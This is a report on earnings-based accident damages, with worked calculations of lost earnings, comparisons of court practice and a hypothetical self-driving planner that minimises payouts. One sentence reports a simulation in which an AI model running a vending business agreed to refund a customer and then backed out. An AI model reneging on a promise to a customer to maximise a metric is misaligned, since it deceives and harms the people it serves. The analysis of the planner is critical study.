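# Earnings-based accident damages and unequal harm prices in automated planning

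## How accident law puts a price on injury, and why a machine might minimise it

When one person carelessly injures or kills another, a court or an insurer works out how much the injurer owes. In many countries, a large part of that sum is the victim's lost income, so the amount owed for the same injury varies with the victim's earnings. Some automated systems, including self-driving cars, choose their actions by comparing numerical penalties for the predicted outcomes. If those penalties included accident damages, the penalty for the same injury would also vary with the victim's earnings.

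A road accident in China shows how large the differences in compensation can be. On 15 December 2005, a loaded truck overturned on a hill in Chongqing and crushed a tricycle taking three teenage girls to school, killing all three. Wang and Zhou (2006), in *Hukou blamed for compensation discrepancy*, reported that the haulage company settled with two of the families for 200,000 yuan each, then about US$24,700. It offered the parents of the third girl, fourteen-year-old He Yuan, 58,000 yuan including funeral expenses, and later raised this to 80,000. He Yuan was a classmate of the other two and had lived in the city for ten years, but her hukou, or household registration, was rural.

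A 2003 rule set the payment for a death at twenty times the average local yearly income, calculated separately for urban and rural residents. In Chongqing those averages were 9,221 and 2,535 yuan, so the payment was 184,420 yuan for a girl with an urban hukou and 50,700 yuan for a girl with a rural one. Sun explains in *Same Life, Different Values* that officials kept the rule for so long because they thought assessing each victim individually would give judges too much discretion, applying the urban rate to everyone would ruin rural injurers, and applying the rural rate to everyone would be unfair to urban families. When a retired manager complained in 2018 that the rule broke the constitution's promise of equality, a legislative office replied that the money was economic relief for the people left behind, not compensation for the lost life.

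China Daily's *Urban-rural gap in personal injury compensation closed* (2022) reports that Chinese courts have used the urban figures for every victim since 1 May 2022, ending the double standard. But damages are unequal wherever they depend on income, even without a registration system.

### What an injurer owes

A tort is an act or omission that harms a person or property and for which the law provides a remedy. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes for it: compensating injured people, deterring harmful conduct and punishing wrongdoers. Deterrence matters most here because it depends on injurers expecting to pay.

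Compensatory damages aim to put the victim where he or she would have been without the accident. They cover economic losses, which have a market price, and non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering, which do not. Economic losses include medical bills, care and lost earnings, meaning the income the victim would have earned without the injury, including income from a capacity to work that had not yet been used. Courts can add punitive damages when the conduct was outrageous, and statutes in some places cap certain kinds of award. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, American courts calculate compensatory damages separately for each plaintiff and include future earnings and costs. The award therefore depends partly on a forecast of that person's life.

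A victim who survives an accident brings their own claim. After a death, many American states allow two kinds of claim, which the New Jersey State Bar Association (2023) describes in a guide for lawyers. A survival action continues the claim the victim would have had, for instance for conscious pain before dying. A wrongful death action compensates relatives for their own financial losses. Where relatives can recover only financial losses, the death of someone who supported nobody, such as a child or a retired person living alone, may cost the injurer little. It may well cost less than a grave injury to the same person, which could mean decades of paid care.

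Whether the injurer owes any damages depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, the claimant must prove that the injurer owed a duty, usually one of reasonable care, and that a breach of it caused the injury. The standard of care is the level of precaution that the court requires, and an injurer who meets it owes nothing, however severe the injury. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm however careful it was. The usual American example is products liability, although it is not fully strict, because the claimant must still show that the product was defective, but not that the seller was careless.

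Self-driving cars fit awkwardly into this scheme. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) points out that the law has so far held manufacturers responsible for faulty cars and drivers responsible for bad driving, but how a self-driving car drives is part of its design. The designer, the company that trained the software, the owner and the fleet manager may all dispute who should pay damages. In this report, "the operator" means whoever ends up paying them.

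### How much care is enough

The best-known account of reasonable care comes from a case about a barge, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). The Anna C broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with her cargo of flour. Her attendant had been away for twenty-one hours. Tugs close by had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on three things: the probability P that the barge will break away, the loss L if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Precaution is due when

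B < P × L.

Suppose a delivery firm can slow its vans on a certain street at a cost of $150 a year in lost time, and doing so would remove a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $2 million injury. The expected loss, P × L, is $200 a year. That is more than $150, so the firm ought to slow down, and it is negligent if it keeps its speed and hits somebody. If slowing down cost $250, the firm could keep its speed and owe nothing.

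A firm that minimises its costs would choose the same speeds under strict liability as under negligence. It would spend $150 to avoid an expected bill of $200, but it would not spend $250. When an accident costs too much to prevent, the victim bears the loss under negligence, and the firm bears it under strict liability.

Hand put no figures into the formula. He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless there was some excuse, and that the attendant could not be expected to stay aboard all the time. Software that compares costs needs numbers for the quantities that judges can leave vague.

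### The planner and its objective

A planner is the part of an automated system that chooses actions, such as speeds and routes, by comparing their predicted costs. Its objective is the formula that adds up those costs. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) describes a simple planner that joins short, ready-made movements into a branching set of possible paths. It then searches for the path with the lowest total of four costs, which cover length, smoothness, clearance from obstacles and areas that traffic rules prohibit.

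A planner can also include risk in the cost function it minimises. The planner in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) simulates many sequences of control commands and estimates the probability of a collision along each resulting path. It adds a weighted penalty for that probability, and a further, very large penalty if the probability passes a set threshold. A language model retunes the cost function when the scene changes or when someone makes a request in ordinary words, but it cannot alter the very large penalty. The planner in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) trades travel efficiency against risk, counting both the risk to the vehicle and the risk it poses to others.

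None of this requires money. But an expected payout, which is the probability of an injury times the money the operator can expect to pay because of it, would fit in the same place as the risk term:

cost of an action = cost of time and energy + p₁D₁ + p₂D₂ + …

Here p₁ is the probability that the action injures person 1, D₁ is what that injury would cost the operator, and the sum covers the vehicle's passengers and everyone it might hit. Each D is a harm price, the sum of money that a planner's objective assigns to injuring or killing a given person. Engineers could set harm prices on other grounds, or use the same one for everybody. If they set harm prices equal to expected compensation, the planner would use a payment that Chinese officials defended as relief for a family as the price of harming the girl.

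Lemley and Casey compare a programmer's options with a court's. A programmer can forbid an act outright (if the light is red, do not enter the junction), which works like an injunction. Or the programmer can give the act a negative weight, which works like liability. The machine will then run the red light whenever the benefit outweighs the penalty. Bans need exceptions, since a driver should cross on red if a truck is bearing down on the car, and someone has to think of every exception beforehand. Lemley and Casey therefore expect designers to handle almost all complex problems with weights.

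### Why the weights might follow liability

The argument for expecting damages awards to end up in those weights comes from *Amoral Machines* (2017), by the legal scholar Bryan Casey. Casey disagrees with the literature that treats the behaviour of self-driving cars as a problem for moral philosophers. He starts from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who in 1897 recommended looking at the law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares nothing for ethics but wants to avoid paying damages or going to jail. Casey argues that a profit-seeking firm is in the same position. It spends money on safety to avoid paying for accidents, so it has a financial reason to prevent only the harms it would have to pay for. He predicts that its machines will follow the same priorities and "will not maximize morality, but minimize liability."

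This is close to the Hand formula, but as Casey notes, Hand's L is the loss to society, while the firm's version includes only the costs the firm expects to bear. The two are equal only where the law makes the firm pay for all of the harm.

In Casey's example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road from behind parked cars, and an automated vehicle cannot stop in time. It can hit all five, or swerve so violently that it overturns with its one passenger inside. If the firm is strictly liable, it must pay for the teenagers whether or not they were at fault. One payout is cheaper than five, so a profit-maximising vehicle swerves. Under contributory negligence, a defence available in some jurisdictions, the firm does not have to pay if the victims' own carelessness contributed to the accident. The teenagers ran out without looking, so the firm would owe them nothing but would still owe the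 passenger. The vehicle therefore hits the five, although Casey remarks that the two cases are morally the same.

He admits that he has simplified by leaving out factors that include insurers, the costs of litigation and administration, technical limits, poor information, managers whose interests differ from the company's, incompetence, the psychology of buyers, bad press, and uncertainty about what courts and regulators will do. He argues that a machine that took all of this into account would be more nuanced but no more ethical. That may be so, but some of these omissions could reverse the result. Lemley and Casey acknowledge this two years later, noting that people might refuse to buy a car that would kill its driver to spare a pedestrian, and that the lost sales could far outweigh any saving in damages. They also suspect that pricing harms in software could change how a jury sees the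 case, and so change the damages the software was meant to predict.

A firm's incentives also may not reach its machine, because a planner responds to money only if somebody has written money into its objective. Lemley and Casey observe that programmers are mostly not economists and may resent interference from the legal department. A car built to minimise travel time within safety limits, with no term for damages, will drive the same way however large the awards become, until someone changes the code. Casey cites Tesla's decision to tie Autopilot's speed closely to the posted limit, but this shows engineers following a clear legal rule and is little evidence of whether they would calculate payouts where no clear rule exists. Still, a system with money as its goal seems able to take that goal very literally. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*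 describes a simulation in which an AI model told to maximise its final bank balance agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar and then backed out.

### Unequal bills

Casey's arithmetic also depends on the payouts being "similarly expensive" for each victim. If the passenger is a surgeon whose death would cost the firm $6 million, and each of the five teenagers' deaths would cost it $500,000, the teenagers' deaths would cost $2.5 million in total. Hitting them would then be cheaper for the firm, even under strict liability.

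Such emergencies will be rare, and Lemley and Casey expect ordinary decisions to matter more, such as where to change lanes, how closely to follow, and how much room to leave a cyclist on one side and a car on the other. A vehicle makes thousands of these choices a day, and each carries a small risk of injuring someone. Human drivers make them too, but hardly ever think about damages when they do. Lemley and Casey describe a 1984 Ohio case about a fatal motorcycle accident that happened around the time a new statute widened what a victim's family could claim. The court reasoned that nobody could expect the defendant to have behaved differently because of the statute. The truck driver in Chongqing braked to avoid a head-on collision, and it is very unlikely that he thought about anyone's household registration.

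Companies have more time to think about damages. *Does Race Influence Tort Damages?* (University of Texas School of Law, 2016) reports the law professor Ronen Avraham's argument that unequal damages may cause businesses to take fewer precautions against accidents that affect women and minorities. A planner with expected payouts in its objective would compare those payouts in every choice of speed or route, even if no manager noticed the difference. The question is whether such a planner would take different precautions depending on who might be hurt. This concerns an objective that someone could build, and does not assume that any car now on the road has one.

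## How to calculate one victim's lost earnings

Whether a payout-minimising planner would treat two people differently depends first on how much their payouts differ. Between people of the same age with the same injury, most of the difference comes from the forecast of lost earnings. In American cases, this forecast often comes from a forensic economist, who estimates financial losses for use in court. The economist predicts what the victim would have earned each year, reduces each figure by the chance that the victim would have died or been out of work by then, and converts the total into a lump sum payable now.

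### From a weekly wage to a lump sum

The calculation starts with base income, which for an employee is usually current pay. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026), the median full-time American employee earned $1,232 a week in the third quarter of 2026, or $64,064 over 52 weeks. A tenth of full-time employees earned less than $634 a week ($32,968 over 52 weeks), and a tenth earned more than $2,919 ($151,788). If the victim has no earnings record, as with a child, courts may use tables of average wages (Avraham, 2015, *Torts and Discrimination*).

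Pay normally rises over a career, so the economist applies a growth rate. *Reflections on the 2017 NAFE Member Survey Results* (Schap, 2018) reported that American forensic economists expected pay and benefits to grow by an average of 2.79% a year over thirty years. A single year is a poor guide to long-term growth. For example, the median weekly wage rose by only 1.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

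Few people work every year until they retire, so economists estimate how many more years someone of a given age can expect to work, known as work-life expectancy. Rosenbaum and Jayanetti (2021), in *Worklife and Unemployment*, did this with American survey data from 2009 to 2018, matching people's answers a year apart. For each age, sex and level of education, they calculated the chances that someone who was employed, unemployed or outside the labour force would be in each of those groups a year later. They then combined these chances with death rates to calculate expected years of employment. A forty-year-old woman with a degree could expect 21.37 more years of employment if she had a job, 19.57 if she was unemployed and 17.36 if she was outside the labour force. Experts rarely need to repeat this work because they can use published tables, including those in *The Markov Model of Labor Force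 Activity 2012-17* (Skoog, Ciecka and Krueger, 2019).

The economist then adds benefits, such as the employer's contributions to a pension and health insurance, often as a percentage of pay. The economist also counts the victim's cooking, cleaning and childcare, which the family may now have to pay for, by multiplying the weekly hours by the hourly cost of hiring someone. The median full-time service worker earns $811 a week, or about $20 an hour for a forty-hour week.

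The economist also discounts future losses because the victim receives the money early and can invest it. The average interest rate in Schap's survey was 3.61%. At that rate, about $700 invested today would replace $1,000 of pay due in ten years.

In most American states, the calculation for a death has one more step, subtracting what the victim would have spent on himself or herself, because the family would never have had that money. Krueger and Albrecht (2016) call this deduction the "key separator" between injury and death calculations, and describe the traditional ways of estimating it as largely ad hoc. Rosenbaum and Ellis (2021), in *Estimating Personal Consumption Rates for Husbands and Wives*, assigned the items in household spending surveys to family members, counting women's suits as spending by women and college tuition as spending by adults. The share of income that each spouse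 consumed fell as income rose and with each additional child. Different statistical methods gave similar shares for most couples. But for childless couples in which both spouses worked and joint income was $15,000, the estimates differed by more than 13 percentage points, so the deduction is least certain for the poorest families.

All of these steps fit into one formula:

PV = (1 − c) × Σ [pₜ × E × (1 + b) + qₜ × H] × [(1 + g) / (1 + r)]ᵗ

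- PV is the present value, the lump sum that replaces the losses.
- Σ means that the economist adds up the results for every year t, starting with t = 1 for the first year after the accident and ending with the last year the victim might have lived.
- E is base income per year, and b is the value of benefits as a fraction of pay.
- pₜ is the probability that the victim would have been alive and in work in year t.
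- H is the yearly value of household work, and qₜ is the probability that the victim would have been alive and able to do it in year t.
- g is the yearly growth rate of pay and r is the yearly interest rate.
- c is the fraction that the victim would have consumed. It is zero if the victim survives.

A surviving victim can also claim the cost of care, which the economist discounts in the same way.

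To calculate the award by hand, one can treat the victim's work-life expectancy, which is the sum of the yearly probabilities pₜ, as continuous full-time work starting now. This slightly overstates the award, because people spread those years over a longer period. With growth of 2.79% and interest of 3.61%, the net discount rate (interest after allowing for growth) is 0.8%, so 21.37 years of work are worth about 19.6 times the first year's loss. British courts apply multipliers of this kind to the yearly loss after tax. The Government Actuary's Department's *Actuarial Tables* (2020), known as the Ogden Tables, list these multipliers by age, sex and retirement age.

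### Six victims

Suppose the same accident could kill or permanently disable any of six people. Three are 40 years old and in the labour force: a high earner on $151,788, a low-wage worker on $32,968, and an unemployed person whose last job paid the median, $64,064. The others are a 40-year-old homemaker, a 75-year-old retired person and a six-year-old child. A disabled victim could do neither paid work nor housework, and would need personal care costing $100,000 a year for life.

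The sums in the table rest on these assumptions:

- The net discount rate is 0.8% for pay, housework and care, and benefits add 20% to pay.
- The three forty-year-olds in the labour force have the work-life expectancies of women with degrees, so that education does not affect the comparison. The child would have worked for 35 years from the age of 22, starting at today's median wage plus growth.
- Housework is worth $20 an hour. Each adult does ten hours a week until 75, as the child would have done from 22, except that the homemaker does forty hours until 65 and the retired person continues for another eight years.
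- The forty-year-olds would live for another 42 years, the retired person for 12 and the child for 74. The disability does not shorten their lives, which is optimistic for so severe an injury.
- The forty-year-olds each support a partner and children, and would have consumed 30% of what they earned or produced. The retired person lives alone, and nobody depends on the child's income.
- After a death, relatives can claim only their own financial losses. The table leaves out funeral costs, hospital bills, taxes, non-economic damages and punitive damages.

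| Victim | Lost earnings and benefits | Lost household work | Lifetime care | Award for death | Award for permanent disability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High earner, 40 | $3.56m | $0.32m | $3.56m | $2.72m | $7.44m |
| Low-wage worker, 40 | $0.77m | $0.32m | $3.56m | $0.76m | $4.65m |
| Unemployed person, 40 | $1.39m | $0.32m | $3.56m | $1.19m | $5.26m |
| Homemaker, 40 | $0 | $1.02m | $3.56m | $0.71m | $4.58m |
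| Retired person, 75 | $0 | $0.08m | $1.14m | $0 | $1.22m |
| Child, 6 | $2.06m | $0.39m | $5.57m | $0 | $8.02m |

The first three columns of figures are losses before any deduction for the victim's own consumption, and rounding explains small differences in the totals.

On these figures, earnings-based damages make children and old people cheap to kill but not cheap to disable. The disabled child receives the largest award in the table, because the operator must pay for 74 years of care and a whole lost career. Disabling the retired person costs $1.22 million, more than killing the low-wage worker.

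The child would receive a larger award than the high earner only if care cost more than about $71,000 a year. For an injury that ended all work but required no care, the high earner would receive $3.88 million, the child $2.45 million and the retired person $80,000. A planner that assigned each person a single price, whatever the injury, would get many of these comparisons wrong.

### Why killing can cost less than injuring

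In every row, death costs less than disability, because a dead victim needs no care and the relatives' claim leaves out what the victim would have consumed. Disabling the low-wage worker costs about six times as much as killing them. The ratio is 2.7 for the high earner, because lost pay makes up more of the award.

Care costs also narrow the gap between awards to rich and poor victims. Porat (2011), in *Misalignments in Tort Law*, observes that high-income victims receive far more on average than low-income victims. The high earner in the table earns 4.6 times as much as the low-wage worker. The award for the high earner's death is 3.6 times as large, but the award for disability is only 1.6 times as large, because both victims need the same care. Income therefore affects the award most when the victim dies, or loses a career without needing much help afterwards.

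The deduction for consumption can change a death award more than the victim's wage does. *Howard v. Crystal Cruises*, a 1994 Ninth Circuit decision about a death at sea, required the court to count the surviving spouse's income when estimating what the victim would have consumed. Suppose the low-wage worker's partner earns the median wage. Deducting 30% of the worker's own pay leaves a loss of about $23,000 a year. Deducting 30% of the couple's joint pay leaves less than $4,000, because the household no longer spends part of the partner's pay on the worker. *Legal Decisions Involving Standards for Damages in Wrongful Death and Personal Injury*, which summarises this case, also notes that Alabama allows only punitive damages for a wrongful death, so the lost-earnings formula does not set the award there.

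### People without a pay cheque

The unemployed person's award is larger than the low-wage worker's because lost earnings include income from an unused capacity to work, known as earning capacity. If the court counted only actual pay, the award for the unemployed person's death would be about $220,000, all of it for housework. Counting earning capacity raises it to $1.19 million.

Once a court does this, being unemployed makes little difference by itself. At the same median wage, an employed person would have lost $1.50 million in earnings and benefits, compared with $1.39 million for the unemployed person. The job the unemployed person could have found matters much more, and the two sides can argue about that. Evidence might include the person's last wage, their qualifications and local demand for their skills. Rosenbaum and Jayanetti contrast an accountant who is the main earner for three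 children, and who would almost certainly look for another job, with a 58-year-old factory worker whose industry is moving abroad and who might give up looking. The factory worker would have fewer expected years of work and probably a lower expected wage.

The table counts only housework in a homemaker's claim, which comes to $1.02 million before any deduction. An expert could argue instead that the homemaker would have returned to paid work. At the median wage, 17.36 years of employment would be worth $1.24 million, but nobody can claim for a paid job and full-time housework during the same hours. The defence could dispute the return to work by citing *Expected Labor Force Activity and Retirement Behavior*, which found that two consecutive years outside the labour force, especially in middle age, are a key indicator of how much people will work later.

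There is also disagreement about whether to deduct consumption when the victim had no pay. *Wrongful Death Damages and Personal Consumption Offsets* argues that there is no economic reason to exempt unpaid victims, since the family still saves what the victim would have consumed. If a homemaker's partner earns the median wage, deducting 30% of that wage from the value of forty hours a week of housework leaves about $22,400 a year. Deducting 30% of the value of the housework, as the table does, leaves about $29,100.

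### What non-economic damages add

Non-economic damages, which compensate for grief, pain or lost companionship, can make the death of a child or a retired person expensive even when nobody depended on them financially. If the law added $1 million for every death, their deaths would cost $1 million each instead of nothing. The high earner's death would cost 2.1 times as much as the low-wage worker's, down from 3.6 times, but the difference would still be $1.95 million. Non-economic damages even out the awards less where a statute caps them.

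For survivors, these damages can favour the young. Avraham notes that courts use life expectancy tables to calculate future non-economic losses as well as future medical costs. At $20,000 per year of suffering, without discounting, the child would receive $1.48 million and the retired person $240,000.

### The inputs that matter most

For an adult in mid-career, the base wage affects lost earnings most, because doubling the wage doubles the lost earnings. Work-life expectancy has the second-largest effect. The table gives the low-wage worker the work-life expectancy of a woman with a degree, but Rosenbaum and Jayanetti estimate only 15.75 more years of employment for a forty-year-old woman whose education ended with high school. That figure averages over women in and out of work, so it is somewhat low for someone with a job. Using it would cut the worker's lost earnings by a quarter, from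 $774,000 to $583,000. Some courts also use separate tables for men and women, or for different races, which changes the result again.

Because a child has not started a career, the expert has to guess the base wage. Full-time workers with at least a bachelor's degree have median earnings of $1,752 a week, compared with $993 for those who stopped after high school. For the six-year-old, lost earnings and benefits come to $2.93 million if the expert predicts a degree and $1.66 million if the expert predicts that the child would have stopped after high school.

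The discount rate has a larger effect still on the child's award, because most of the losses lie decades ahead. The following awards for permanent disability differ only in the net discount rate:

| Net discount rate | Child, 6 | High earner, 40 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.75% | $14.19m | $9.62m |
| 0.8% | $8.02m | $7.44m |
| 1.35% | $6.70m | $6.84m |
| 2.5% | $4.76m | $5.81m |

The highest and lowest of these rates were both in use in the United Kingdom in 2020, when the Government Actuary's Department recorded a rate of −0.75% for Scotland and +2.5% for Northern Ireland. British rates allow for tax and price inflation but not for growth in real wages, so they match the formula only loosely. Still, a disabled child's award could be almost three times as large in Scotland as in Northern Ireland. Both places have since moved to +0.5%.

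A small change in the net rate can reverse which of the two victims receives more. Forensic economists' average answers in 2006 were 3.68% for growth and 5.08% for interest, which give a net rate of 1.35%, and the high earner receives more than the child. Their average answers in 2017 give a net rate of 0.8%, and the child receives more. Individual experts differed by more than this within a single year. In Schap's 2017 results, the middle half of the answers ranged from 2.33% to 3.20% for growth and from 3.00% to 4.15% for interest. Combining the ends of those ranges gives net rates from −0.2% to 1.8%, so two experts whose answers fall within them could disagree about which victim would cost the operator more to disable.

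## Where group averages and flat sums replace the individual's income

Courts can estimate much of an adult's lost earnings from a wage record. A six-year-old has none, and even for an adult, someone must estimate how long the person would have lived and kept working. Courts fill these gaps with statistics about people similar to the victim. Legal systems differ on which similarities courts may consider, so the same injury to the same child can cost an operator very different amounts in different places.

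### Life expectancy, working life and wages

Dominioni's *Biased Damages Awards* compares how courts in the United States, England, France and Italy use statistical tables of life expectancy, working life and wages. The American tables often give separate figures for men and women and for different races, while blended tables combine all groups.

Wage tables affect children most. Dominioni multiplied each group's average American income for 2015 by 35 years of work, roughly as a court might for a two-year-old. The result was $2.12 million for a white boy, $1.36 million for a Black boy, $1.27 million for a white girl and $1.07 million for a Black girl. These figures assume the same working life for every child. American tables of working life show shorter ones for women and for Black people, so using those tables as well would widen the gaps.

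The other two tables, for life expectancy and working life, can produce different estimates for adults who earn the same. PropertyCasualty360, an insurance trade publication, describes two 30-year-old fast-food managers, each earning $60,000 a year, who are killed by a drunk driver. With split tables, the estimate of lost earnings is $2,069,865 for a white man and $1,666,297 for a Black man. Because their pay is identical, the whole difference of about $404,000 comes from these two tables, which give the Black man a lower pₜ, the yearly chance of being alive and in work in the earlier formula. The working-life table probably accounts for most of the difference, since most men in both groups live to retirement age.

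Many American experts use group averages to project an injured person's earnings. The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 41* (2019) cite a survey in which nearly half of forensic economists said they considered race in these projections, and 92% said they considered sex. A Rhode Island statute admits tables titled "Work Life Estimates: Effects of Race and Education" as evidence, according to *Reconsidering the Use of Race-Based Norms in Estimating Future Earnings Capacity*, an article for vocational experts.

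The usual defence of split tables is that they are more precise. Stan Smith, a forensic economist in Chicago, told PropertyCasualty360 that economists like figures to be as specific to the person as possible. In the same article, the law professor Martha Chamallas objects that Baptists earn less on average than Catholics, yet nobody proposes using religion to predict a victim's pay. Group figures also go out of date, and the error differs between groups. In 1995 the Census Bureau projected a life expectancy of 62.5 years for Black males born in 2015. Dominioni compares this with the actual figure for 2014, which was 72.5 years. For white males the projection was only about four years too low. The precision argument is therefore weakest for children, the victims for whom courts most need the tables, because their losses lie furthest in the future.

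Tables split by sex do not always lower a woman's award. American women live about five years longer than men on average, so a woman with a lifelong disability may receive more for care, even if she receives less for lost earnings.

### American courts and legislatures

James McMillan sued New York City for his pain and medical care after a 2003 Staten Island ferry crash left him quadriplegic. Statistics presented at trial suggested that Black people with spinal injuries survive for fewer years than others, and a shorter life expectancy would have reduced the years of care the city had to pay for. The judge, Weinstein (2008), refused to use the racial figures in *McMillan v. City of New York*. He considered racial categories unreliable after centuries of mixed ancestry, cited research that attributed much of the gap in life expectancy to income and neighbourhood, and held that using the figures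 would violate the Constitution. However, he still relied on statistics for men.

Seven years later the same judge heard the case of a small boy with lead poisoning whose family had rented a Brooklyn apartment with lead paint. The landlord's economist reported that only 13.1% of Hispanic men had a bachelor's degree, which implied that the boy would probably not have got one. Weinstein (2015), in *G.M.M. v. Kimpson*, told the jury to consider the boy's own family instead. His father had a bachelor's degree and his mother a master's. The family's expert had traced the education of fourteen relatives and found that 60% had finished a bachelor's degree. After the ruling, the landlord's economist put the boy's economic loss at $2,509,542 if he would have completed a bachelor's degree and $1,384,776 if he would have stopped after high school, a difference of more than $1.1 million. The jury awarded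 $2,005,000 in total.

This method helped a boy with educated parents. It would help a child whose parents left school early much less, and Weinstein notes that lead paint mostly poisons children from poor families. In the earlier example, predicting a degree added about $1.3 million to the six-year-old's lost earnings and benefits. A court that predicts a child's education from the parents' education keeps most of that difference between children of more and less educated parents.

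Other judges have rejected tables split by race or sex without ruling on whether they are constitutional. In 1987 a federal court in Rhode Island rejected an expert's 40% cut to the estimate of a female victim's working life. In *United States v. Bedonie* (2004), a Utah criminal case, the judge had to set restitution for the death of a Native American man. He ordered a new calculation that ignored race and sex, and the estimate of lost income rose from $433,562 to as much as $850,959. But a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and since 2018 three state legislatures have passed laws on the use of such tables.

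Oregon's law was the first in the country to prohibit the use of racial or ethnic data in calculating damages for lost earnings, according to Newell's *HB 4008 A Staff Measure Summary* (2018). The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *HB 4008* (2018) makes earnings forecasts inadmissible if they take race or ethnicity into account, and requires judges to tell juries to ignore both. It does not cover sex. California followed in 2019 with SB 41, which prohibits reducing damages for lost earnings because of race, ethnicity or gender. New Jersey's law, in force since January 2022, adds gender identity and sexual orientation. The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Prohibiting discrimination in calculation of certain damages* (2023) also forbids awards based on statistical tables alone, unless every party agrees.

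The wording of these laws affects expected payouts. In all three states, the ban on racial adjustments covers lost earnings but does not expressly cover the life-expectancy figures in a claim for future care, which were the issue in McMillan's case. In California and New Jersey, the ban expressly prohibits only reductions.

A federal bill would go further in some respects. Senator Cory Booker introduced the U.S. Senate's *Fair Calculations in Civil Damages Act of 2025* (2025) on 26 June 2025, and the House received a companion bill the same day. The bill would stop federal courts from basing damages on earnings forecasts that account for race, ethnicity or sex, including gender identity and sexual orientation. State courts, which hear most accident cases, would receive only guidance. The bill would also commission a study of how forecasts should treat age and disability, without changing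 the rules on either. In July 2026, PolicySoup's *Fair Calculations in Civil Damages Act of 2025* (2025) still listed the Senate version as in committee. Earlier versions failed, and this one will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

All of these reforms leave income, age and unemployment in the calculation. Under any of them, the high earner's death in the earlier example would still cost 3.6 times as much as the low-wage worker's, and the retired person's relatives would still have no lost earnings to claim. An expert could still argue that an unemployed victim would have found only badly paid work, as long as the argument did not use race or sex. Damages would also still differ between groups when the victims had jobs, because the forecast starts from actual pay. If an employer pays a woman less than her male colleagues, an injurer who disables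 her will also pay less.

### Judging a child by the family

European courts had fewer group distinctions to remove. Dominioni found in 2018 that English, French and Italian courts used no racial tables, and that French and Italian wage figures did not separate men from women. Both countries did use separate life-expectancy figures for each sex, which tend to raise women's awards because women live longer. Until 2015, Italian courts often multiplied the yearly loss by rates from the 1911 census, when average life expectancy was 54.9 years. These rates were the same for both sexes. Then the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's highest civil court, told judges to use newer, more accurate figures that separated men from women.

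English courts gave sex a larger role. The Ogden multipliers differ by sex, and in *Van Wees v. Karkour* (2007) the judge accepted that a woman's award should reflect the gender pay gap, though he expected the gap to narrow and allowed for that.

When the victim is a child, courts in all three countries consider the family's social and economic position. They therefore keep the difference between a child of graduates and a child of parents with little schooling, which also remained after *Kimpson*.

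British judges have recently disagreed about whether forecasts of this kind are good enough. The UK Supreme Court's *CCC v Sheffield Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* (2026) concerned a girl who suffered a severe brain injury at birth in 2015 because of a hospital's negligence. She is expected to live to 29. Both sides agreed that she would otherwise have worked until 68, and that her lost earnings up to 29 came to £160,000. They disagreed about the "lost years" after that, when she would have been earning but will probably be dead. English courts had long awarded damages for lost years to adults and adolescents, but a 1982 Court of Appeal decision denied them to young children, on the ground that these claimants had no dependants and never would.

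On 18 February 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that decision by four votes to one. Lord Reed, for the majority, reasoned that these damages compensate the girl for her own loss, so it makes no difference whether anyone would have depended on her. There is little evidence of what any young child will earn, but the parties had agreed on her earnings up to age 29, and the same evidence could support an estimate for later years. The court sent the case back to the trial judge to decide whether she should receive anything for those years and, if so, how much.

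Lady Rose agreed about dependants but dissented on the evidence. She argued that a court knows something about an adult's abilities but has to make assumptions about a young child from such things as gender, family background and social class, even though damages are supposed to compensate the particular claimant. She accepted guesswork about earnings during the child's lifetime because a living claimant needs money for care, but she saw no such need after death. Her objection also applies to *Kimpson*, because a forecast based on the parents, though more specific than one based on ethnicity, is still a forecast about other people.

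The ruling makes it more expensive to injure a child in a way that shortens their life. Suppose the six-year-old in the earlier example could expect to live only to 29, and would have spent half of any later income on living expenses. On the same assumptions as before, damages for lost earnings and benefits would be about $460,000 if they excluded the lost years and $1.26 million if they included them. Care would cost $2.09 million instead of $5.57 million, because the child would need it for 23 years rather than 74, so the shorter life would still make the injury much cheaper overall.

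### Using the national average

In *Migdal Insurance v. Abu Hanna* (2005), Israel's Supreme Court held that courts should normally start from the national average wage when calculating a child's lost earnings, whatever the child's sex, ethnic origin or family circumstances. A road accident had injured a baby girl from an Arab village, and the insurer wanted to base her lost earnings on less than that average. Applied to the American figures, the court's approach would give every six-year-old the $2.06 million based on the median wage. This is less than a child of graduates would receive under *Kimpson* and more than a child of parents without degrees would.

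An average wage is easy to apply to a child, but most adult victims have a wage of their own, and judges must predict how it would have grown. Israeli courts may not use tables split by ethnicity or sex for this, but their predictions have still differed between groups. In 236 District Court judgments on road accidents, all but three of them from 1988 or later, judges predicted a monthly wage 2,751 shekels lower for Arabs and 2,556 shekels lower for Mizrahi Jews (whose families came from the Middle East and North Africa) than for Ashkenazi Jews (whose families came from Europe). The predicted wage was 693 shekels lower for women than for men. These differences control for the plaintiff's pay before the accident, age, disability and year of accident. For comparison, the median gross monthly income in 2019 was about 7,500 shekels.

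The gaps remained after allowing for occupation, and among plaintiffs over 35, whose pay should already have reflected most of their education and any discrimination by employers. Awards for medical costs and non-economic harm showed no such gaps, which suggests that the gaps come from how courts predict careers. But the sample is small, plaintiffs' ethnicity was inferred mainly from their surnames, and the judgments may not mention everything that affected a person's prospects. The sample also covers years on both sides of *Abu Hanna*, and nearly everyone in it already had a wage, so it cannot show what that ruling changed for children. Still, the evidence gives an operator a reason to doubt that a ban on split tables makes expected payouts equal.

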